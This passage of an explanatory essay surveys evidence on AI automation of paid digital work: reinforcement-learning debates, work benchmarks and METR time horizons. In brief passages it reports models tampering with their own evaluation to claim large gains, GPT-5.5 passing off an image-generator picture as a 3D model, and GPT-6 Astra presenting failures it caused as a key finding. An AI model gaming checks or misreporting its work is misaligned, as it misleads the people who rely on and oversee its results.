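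Beren Millidge, who wrote the essay on data discussed earlier and is chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, at first agreed with Ord's reasoning and was puzzled that reinforcement learning kept working. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026), he accepts the count of bits but argues that most of the bits in pretraining have little to do with whether a solution works. Many help predict a particular word in the middle of a solution, for example, while the single bit from reinforcement learning is entirely about whether the solution succeeds.

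Millidge has some evidence for this. Developers can also train a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token, which supplies far more information from the same text. He reports that this works less well than reinforcement learning, though it should work much better if the number of bits were what mattered. He adds that reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of training steps, and that strong gains sometimes appear within ten.

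A few bits are enough only if the model starts close to the goal. Reinforcement learning could not teach a language from scratch, so developers first bring the model closer to the target behaviour through mid-training, the shorter stage that the K2 Team ran after pretraining. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discussed this with Millidge, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT, and Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张), a Chinese summary and partial translation of the conversation, reports Millidge's estimate that mid-training takes a model about 80% of the way to its final form. O'Neill suggested that the success rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%, and that progress looks smooth only because developers average over dozens of tasks.

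Ord and Millidge disagree less than it first appears. Ord had already acknowledged that some bits of information are worth much more than others. Both expect reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the tasks developers choose and much less elsewhere. Ord expects this because the model receives so little information, and Millidge because all of that information concerns the chosen task. If they are right, spectacular results in mathematics are weaker evidence of ability in other work than they would have been when progress came from pretraining.

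### Proving theorems and choosing them

Even in mathematics, some work has no score. Ord argues in the August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only part of the subject. Mathematicians also decide which questions to ask and occasionally open a new field.

There are more possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe. If a machine could settle any statement in a microsecond but took them in no sensible order, it would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. It also could not find good questions by generating and rating them all. People somehow find the important questions while considering almost none of the others.

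Creating a new field is harder still. Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas behind curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this, and no good training signal, because no program can score whether a question is worth asking. The results of October and November came after his essay but don't address this point, because people had posed the problems that the AI systems solved. Terence Tao made a similar distinction in a talk covered by the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), where he said that giving and checking a proof is one of several stages in solving a problem.

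This argument has limited relevance to paid work in general, because very few people are paid to found a field of mathematics. But many jobs require a milder version of the same skill. A manager decides which complaint deserves attention, and a lawyer decides which of many possible arguments to make. It often takes months to find out whether such a choice was good, if anyone finds out at all.

### Does the skill carry over?

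Before language models, reinforcement learning had a discouraging record of carrying skills from one task to another. DeepMind hoped that a system trained on one Atari video game would learn the next one faster, but, as Ord recounts, training on one game usually interfered with learning another. DeepMind's board-game program was superhuman at Go but couldn't have played noughts and crosses. Those systems learned from scratch, however. A language model starts with broad knowledge from pretraining, and reinforcement learning changes its weights so little that the model tends to keep its older skills.

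Researchers who train today's models report that skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over to some other tasks. In 张's translation, Schulman says that skill has spread from checkable tasks to less checkable ones, and that nobody had a reason to expect this. He compares it to the original surprise that predicting text leads to something like understanding. Millidge told Patel that generalisation from reinforcement learning happens in practice, although he writes in his essay that it does not reach far.

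Schulman also noted that after reinforcement learning, models reuse the same themes and character names when they write fiction. Training a model towards what scores well narrows the range of what it produces, which is a drawback for work that is valued partly for its variety.

Contest results give another reason for caution. Ashvin Nair, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI before joining the coding company Cursor, was surprised by how little a gold-medal score in the informatics olympiad changed the world, according to Web Directions' *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. In mathematics, Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he has no doubt that some would follow if people came to understand the ideas. Both observations concern the usefulness of the results as much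 as the skill of the models, so they are weak evidence about whether that skill transfers to other work.

A stronger test would be to train a model on tasks from some occupations and compare it with a copy without that training on occupations left out of the training. Schulman and Millidge were speaking from experience and offered no such comparison. Their reports make it hard to argue that nothing carries over, but they don't show that a model trained on proofs and programs will become a competent claims adjuster.

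### An environment for every job

If developers can train models on the jobs themselves, they don't need to wait for skills to carry over from other tasks. This training requires an environment, which consists of a simulated workplace, a supply of tasks and a way to score the results. For a clerk who pays invoices, the environment might contain a copy of the accounting software, an inbox and 300 invoices, some of them duplicates. A program can score the work by comparing the finished accounts with the correct ones.

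The same clerk also has to write to a supplier whose invoice was refused, and no program can look up whether the letter is good. Developers handle such tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. An experienced clerk might give four points for stating the right reason, three for saying what the supplier should do next, two for getting the amounts right and one for tone. A second language model reads each letter and awards the points, and the total replaces the 1 or 0 in the training round described above. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, Kyle Corbitt of the computing company CoreWeave argues that Chinese developers have gained more from using language models as judges than from training directly on example answers.

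Work that can be scored with a rubric still isn't fully checkable. Training rewards whatever earns points, including a confident but wrong reason that the grading model doesn't detect, and a criterion the expert forgot to write down doesn't affect the score. Programs that check answers can also be fooled. Wiblin's interview with Ord mentions models that reported hundredfold improvements after tampering with their own evaluation. Somebody also has to decide what good work looks like. Schulman said that the teams responsible for the later stages of training need many people because people must judge how a model should behave in countless situations.

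SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* predicts that training on checkable tasks will produce more coherent agents, which will progress to fully automating remote office work. It suggests that reinforcement learning could be the last paradigm needed before AGI. Millidge is more critical of the industry's plan. Models are still bad at exploring, or discovering useful behaviour that nobody has shown them. He writes that the apparent remedy is to collect human data covering nearly every economically valuable task, to show models enough examples of people exploring that they learn the general skill, or both.

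The need for so much coverage does point to a missing ability, since a new employee doesn't need thousands of scored rehearsals of the job. But the plan could still work. Building environments is engineering and data collection, the smallest kind of breakthrough by the grading used earlier, and it may be affordable. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy has a thousand desk occupations and each needs a hundred environments at $100,000 apiece. The total cost would be $10 billion, spent once and shared among every employer who uses the model. Millidge thinks pretraining looks general only because predicting text involves an enormous variety of small tasks. If he is right, a large enough collection of environments might produce similar breadth.

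The calculation assumes that jobs with the same title are alike, but two firms' invoice clerks use different software, deal with different suppliers and follow different unwritten rules, all of which change. When Patel asked what could prevent a radical transformation by 2036, Millidge described AI that excels at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but is held back by a "persistent sim-to-real gap", a lasting difference between simulation and reality. He thought this unlikely, but he expected AI to take a long time to reach many niche areas it could learn in principle, because nobody will have assigned the computation to them.

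Environments therefore look like a plausible way to teach models common, fairly standard desk work whose quality can be judged soon after it is done. They are least suited to work that is rare, is specific to one employer or has results that take a long time to become clear. A month-long attempt that ends in one pass-or-fail score gives the model at most one bit of information.

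## How much paid digital work AI systems complete today

The best AI systems do as well as a professional on about a sixth of paid digital projects in one test and about three-quarters in another. In both tests, people compared a system's finished work with a professional's. But the tests cover different kinds of work, and neither is representative of what people do at computers.

### Freelance projects

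The lower figure comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, for an average of $41 each. The final set has 240 projects, which originally took people more than 6,000 hours and cost almost $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

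An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The team first tried a checklist for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the freelancer. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but evaluators would often agree by chance because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

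In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or six. The agent earned $1,720, about 1.2% of the total value, according to Scale AI, the data company that helped build the index. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were not good enough for a paying client. Another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as videos that stopped too early and empty folders.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1% on 218 of the projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation before it covered the other 22. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives the figure as 15.8%, which would be 38 of all 240 projects. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after these tests.

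Better models account for only part of the rise. In a review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the first agents had only an hour per project and little relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each draft until it found nothing more to fix or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

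In one project that Fable 5 failed, the client wanted the emerald-cut stone in an engagement ring replaced with a marquise-cut one, a pointed oval. The job required a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged that it was not acceptable as finished work.

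On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface detail.

An evaluator can catch a fake like this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting it. The Center built an AI judge to do this and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, more than double the figures from human evaluators, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Developers who used such a judge to score training attempts would often reward work that clients reject.

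### Office tasks

The higher figure comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and chose occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a customer, using a price spreadsheet and international standards found on the web. The tasks take professionals seven hours on average.

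Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is the AI's, and choose the better one or call it a tie. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that this grading took about an hour per task. In those early results, the professionals won narrowly. The AI systems lost mainly because they formatted their work badly or didn't follow the instructions exactly, and less often because of factual errors. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. It won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%.

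Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark has 480 tasks created by professionals in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each takes an expert about two hours. The agent works in a simulated office containing many files it doesn't need. One task asks whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folders also hold documents about another client and other countries' privacy rules. A language model checks each answer against a list of facts. The best score was 24% in January 2026, according to BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace*, and 30% in February.

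The table compares the three tests in February 2026, when Brand and Burnham reviewed them together.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | real freelance projects | experts wrote them | experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI |
| Typical product | designs, video, 3D models | documents and spreadsheets | short written answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
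| Files supplied | only what is needed | only what is needed | many irrelevant ones |
| Judge | people | people | a language model |
| Best score | 4% | 74% | 30% |

### Why the scores are so far apart

Task length does not seem to explain the gap between RLI and GDPval scores, even though RLI projects take people four times as long. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on RLI do not fall as the human working time rises. Models can fail at music transcription that a professional would do quickly, yet they finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests, but its best score was less than half of GDPval's.

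Differences in grading don't explain much of the gap either. Both GDPval and RLI compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. Experts might be more lenient when comparing two reports than when deciding what a client would pay for, but leniency alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 4% and 74%.

GDPval and RLI differ most in what the systems have to produce. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and the results are mostly text and office files. RLI uses projects that an evaluator can judge by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of design, animation, 3D modelling and audio. These projects often require the agent to operate graphical software and notice when something looks wrong, and current systems are much weaker at this than at writing.

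Leaving out back-end programming, which is work on the part of a web application that users don't see, also lowers the RLI score, because software is one of the areas where AI systems do best. Mazeika and colleagues excluded it because evaluators could not easily judge it in their web viewer. But they also excluded projects that required dealing with other people, and including those might have lowered the score.

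APEX-Agents is mostly text, like GDPval, but AI scores lower on it, probably partly because of the irrelevant files. Reviewers also used language models to find ways to make its tasks harder, so a score of 30% does not mean that AI can do 30% of a corporate lawyer's work.

Of the three, GDPval covers the widest range of occupations, so it is the best guide to desk work in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider GDPval's way of choosing tasks a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their own test of 206 tasks, on which GPT-6.2 Astra came first, covers areas such as chip design, finance and law but leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for comparing the most advanced models, but it is less useful for finding out whether AI can do *most* work, because many people work in the industries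 it omits.

### Work that is good enough to use

Employers don't always need work as good as a specialist's. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, used thousands of workers' ratings of AI output across more than 3,000 tasks to examine how automation arrives. It could come as a "crashing wave", with sudden surges in ability on a few tasks, or as a "rising tide", with steadier improvement on many tasks at once.

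The evidence so far suggests that AI is improving gradually across many tasks. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* reports that AI can already complete 50% to 75% of text-based tasks without edits. Mertens and colleagues project average success rates of 80% to 95% on most text tasks by 2029, at minimally sufficient quality.

This is a lower standard than matching a professional, and the projection assumes that recent progress continues. Even if the projection is right, 5% to 20% of results would still be unusable, and somebody would have to find them. Thinking Aides' *Rising Tides* criticises optimistic summaries for leaving out the study's warnings that near-perfect performance may be years away and that widespread automation may take longer where errors are unacceptable.

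Steady improvement in quality could still cause sudden changes in how much work employers give to AI. Suppose quality rises by five points a year on some scale, and most tasks in an occupation require a score between 80 and 85. AI would be of limited use for years and then become good enough for most of the occupation's tasks within one year. This may partly explain the jump in RLI scores, because a project counts only if the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

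### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

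Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the jobs, because they may have met the easier criteria first.

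The remaining errors can be serious. In its pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Another researcher would need to understand the experiment to spot the mistake, so checking the work could take much of the time the AI saved.

In November, Epoch published results for six newer models, and again none met its standard for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

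The AI systems also ranked their own output above better work by people, which is a reason to doubt that AI reviewers can always correct poor AI work.

If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, while OpenAI's did not change. However, a handful of tasks at one research organisation is too few to show much of a trend. The test's advantage is that the graders do this work themselves and know what they would accept from a colleague.

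### Do these tasks tell us about jobs?

Brand and Burnham doubt that even very high scores on RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents would mean that AI could take over whole occupations. In all three tests, the agent works alone from one fixed set of instructions and hands in a result. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want until they see a draft. Employees ask questions, keep track of several projects and take account of company policies that aren't in the request. The test makers also removed private information from the data, which may have simplified it.

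They expect high scores to change jobs roughly as coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time doing the work themselves and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results.

The main reply is that scores are rising fast. The best RLI score increased about sixfold in roughly eight months, and the Center for AI Safety argues that this increase directly measures how quickly AI is becoming able to automate remote work. In a small example from its own office, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

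Rapid progress is a good reason to doubt that AI will stay bad at these projects, but it does less to address Brand and Burnham's concern about the parts of a job that the tests leave out. For example, a system could score 100% on RLI without ever asking a client a question.

Some newer tests include more of the missing conditions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports on one that places agents in working business systems for areas such as human resources and customer service, where each step affects later ones. Software grades the final state of the databases. In July, Fable 5 led with 51%. Epoch's staff-work test also provides an organisation's context. The results suggest that realistic surroundings make the work harder, but they don't identify any kind of office work at which the systems are useless.

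The tests can also underestimate AI. When a freelancer designs a ring with clumsy prongs, the client usually points them out and lets the freelancer fix them, but the AI agents got no feedback from a person. An AI system that needs two rounds of corrections fails these tests, but it might still save an employer a lot of time.

### The hardest work now

Projects that depend on specialised visual software remain very difficult for AI systems, as do transcribing music and testing a game while it runs. This may be changing as models get better at operating a computer through its screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also took about half as long per task. Better control of the software won't be enough if a model can't recognise when a finished design, such as a ring, looks poorly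 made.

The difficulty in office work is often combining details from many places. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of 91 tasks, of which the best-scoring model, Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed points that a person would notice only by combining several sources. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular models scored less than 25% on a broader University of California, Berkeley test of job tasks from more than 50 industries.

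Open-ended work is also hard for AI systems because the instructions don't specify everything that matters. The models in Epoch's test were better at coding and data analysis than at designing an informative experiment or learning a house style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch's graphics as examples but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

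A tax case in *DAYJOB* (2026), a test by Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, shows how an agent can miss a problem that the request doesn't mention. A client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax purposes. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It did not warn her, as a good accountant would have, that she would lose the tax break if she sold after about the end of August 2027.

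## Reliability on long tasks

Agents in the Remote Labor Index did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. But in software, agents fail much more often at tasks that take programmers longer. METR, a research nonprofit, used this pattern to create a widely quoted measure of AI progress called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to do it, at which an agent succeeds half the time. The best models' horizon rose from about four minutes in 2023 to about a working week in late 2026.

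Most employers need work to succeed far more than half the time, so it matters how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer and whether more training slows the decline.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to do the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They work as fast as they can, generally from the same instructions that the agents get. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had too few valid times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

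Each agent then attempts every task six times. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a failure, and staff review suspicious runs in case the agent cheated. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero.

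The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. METR has in mind work like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

### The trend, and where the tasks run out

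*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. A later forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and expected a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that growth had not returned to that pace by November 2026, when the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

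The estimates have become less precise as the models have improved. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used. In its January note on that suite, METR (2026) counted only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for just five of them.

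METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon might really be 7 or 37 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

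Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress after GPT-4 less impressive than it looks on METR's chart. The finding doesn't affect the more recent growth, because difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes.

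### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun has made the best-known argument for expecting models to struggle with long tasks. In talks since 2023, he has argued that a model that writes one token at a time has some chance, e, of straying from every correct answer at each token. If it can never recover, the chance that an output of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, 37% of 1,000-token outputs would be correct, but only about one in 22,000 of those with 10,000 tokens. LeCun thinks better training can lower e, but only a redesign can remove the exponential decline.

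The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. But a programming agent that makes a mistake often gets an error message and fixes the code. An agent that makes a serious mistake on 2% of steps would complete a 200-step task only 1.8% of the time if it repaired none of its mistakes. If it noticed and repaired nine out of ten, it would succeed 67% of the time. Success still declines exponentially with task length, but how fast it declines depends on how often the agent makes mistakes that it fails to repair.

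Models seem to have become better at this. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier errors made later ones more likely, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. When Qwen3 reasoned before each answer, its accuracy stayed fairly stable through 100 turns.

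Attempts to fix mistakes can also introduce new errors. When researchers asked models to reconsider their answers, the models sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. An agent can learn from a failed test that something is broken, but it may get no such signal on work that software can't check.

### The half-life model

Toby Ord noticed that a formula much like LeCun's fits METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, then, as Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, shows:

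success = 0.5^(t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them ruins the whole.

For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the formula gives a 71% chance of success on an eight-hour task. The agent reaches 80% on tasks of up to about five hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. On a month of work (160 hours), it succeeds 0.1% of the time.

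METR also publishes 80% horizons, so we can check part of this. The table uses Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's results for GPT-5 as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and the 80% figure for Mythos from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, half-life model | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
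| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos (early) | at least 16 hours | about 5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

All three models are less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts. Part of the gap may come from how METR estimates the horizons, because it reads both off a fitted curve. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes would lower the recent 50% horizons, and many would raise the 80% ones. Lower 50% horizons or higher 80% horizons would bring the results closer to Ord's formula.

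### A failure rate that changes

Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out:

success = 0.5^((t/T)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early stages is more likely to finish. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord has since said Hamilton is probably right that the failure rate falls.

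A κ of about 0.7 would match the GPT-5 and Mythos figures in the table. With a 16-hour horizon, it raises the chance of completing a month of work from 0.1% to 3%. But the agent also fails more often early on, so it is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about two minutes. With the human κ and the same horizon, the chance of completing the month of work would be 20%.

Ord found that people's success in METR's data falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which would mean 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. This may be because people learn a task as they work on it, which AI systems mostly don't do. Ord also pointed out a more mundane explanation. METR's curve for people combines strong and weak performers, and the weak ones drop out early, so the average failure rate falls even if each person's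 rate is constant. Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect on the curves for AI systems.

METR's results for GPT-5 cover six attempts at each task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have had the same result on only about one task in 32. Many of the failures therefore come from particular tasks that the model can't do, rather than from random slips. An employer can pay for another attempt after a random slip, but more attempts won't help much if the model lacks the necessary skill.

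### What METR's tasks leave out

Like those in the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, METR's tasks are tidy, with clear goals and no other people to work with. They also need no knowledge of a particular company, so METR compares its human completion times to those of a new employee or an outside contractor. METR found that agents did worse on less tidy tasks, and substantially worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. In another experiment, summarised in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source software would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests.

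METR found similar exponential trends in fields outside software but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon one hundredth of software's 16 hours, or about ten minutes, would be two years behind software if it too improved tenfold a year. But Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

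*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measures how OpenAI's agents perform on its own staff's research work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. Their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was slightly less than three hours, much shorter than the working week that METR's tasks suggest.

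The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculated that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index, and because some of the tasks that staff assign may be impossible for anyone.

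Still, if the half-life model held for OpenAI's internal work, 46% success at about three hours would imply 80% success at about 50 minutes, not 16 minutes. The two figures may not cover exactly the same models and tasks, but they suggest that agents fail many short assignments for reasons mostly unrelated to length, such as not knowing something everyone in the office knows.

METR's November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's research. Staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at designing tests. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was "clearly below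 the bar". There are still too few of these tasks to fit a trend.

### More training or a new idea?

On software tasks with automatic tests, reliability looks like a matter of degree. Early in 2026 there were signs of a problem, because METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for a 50% success rate but only 63 minutes for 80%. Mythos then closed most of that gap. Between GPT-5 and the early version of Mythos, the 50% horizon grew about sevenfold and the 80% horizon slightly more.

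If this continues, the exact shape of the curve won't matter much. An employer who wants 99% success on eight-hour tasks would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours under the half-life model, or about 3,400 hours with a κ of 0.7. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, AI models would reach those horizons in 14 and 23 months, respectively. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

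The evidence that current methods lack a necessary idea is weaker. Hamilton found that larger models fail less often but saw no sign that their κ was moving towards the human value. The estimates cover few models and are very uncertain, and the mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Some people take the result to mean that the design itself lacks something, because a person on a long project gets better at it while an agent can only reread its notes. Trained reasoning, which seems to have helped models recover from errors, was a new algorithm, so another advance of that size might help again. The steady growth since then gives little reason to think that software tasks require one.

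It is harder to be confident about messy work. If agents fail 16-minute assignments in a real office, making them reliable for longer won't be enough. They also need to understand what the people they work for want and recognise when they have got it wrong. If current methods lack an essential idea, it probably concerns those abilities more than the ability to work for longer.

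## Learning on the job

A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week has usually stopped making it by the third. An AI agent can also take a correction, but only as text it has to reread each time, because its weights don't change after training. It lacks continual learning, which, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, frequently tops the list when people ask researchers what is missing on the path to AGI.

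### The assistant that never improves

Patel (2025) made the best-known version of the argument in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy his podcast's transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit a language model, but he rated the results "5/10". He blamed the models' inability to learn on the job rather than a lack of intelligence. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. His editors had become very good that way, without anyone designing a training environment for each part of their work.

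He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. A student has to leave at the first mistake, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

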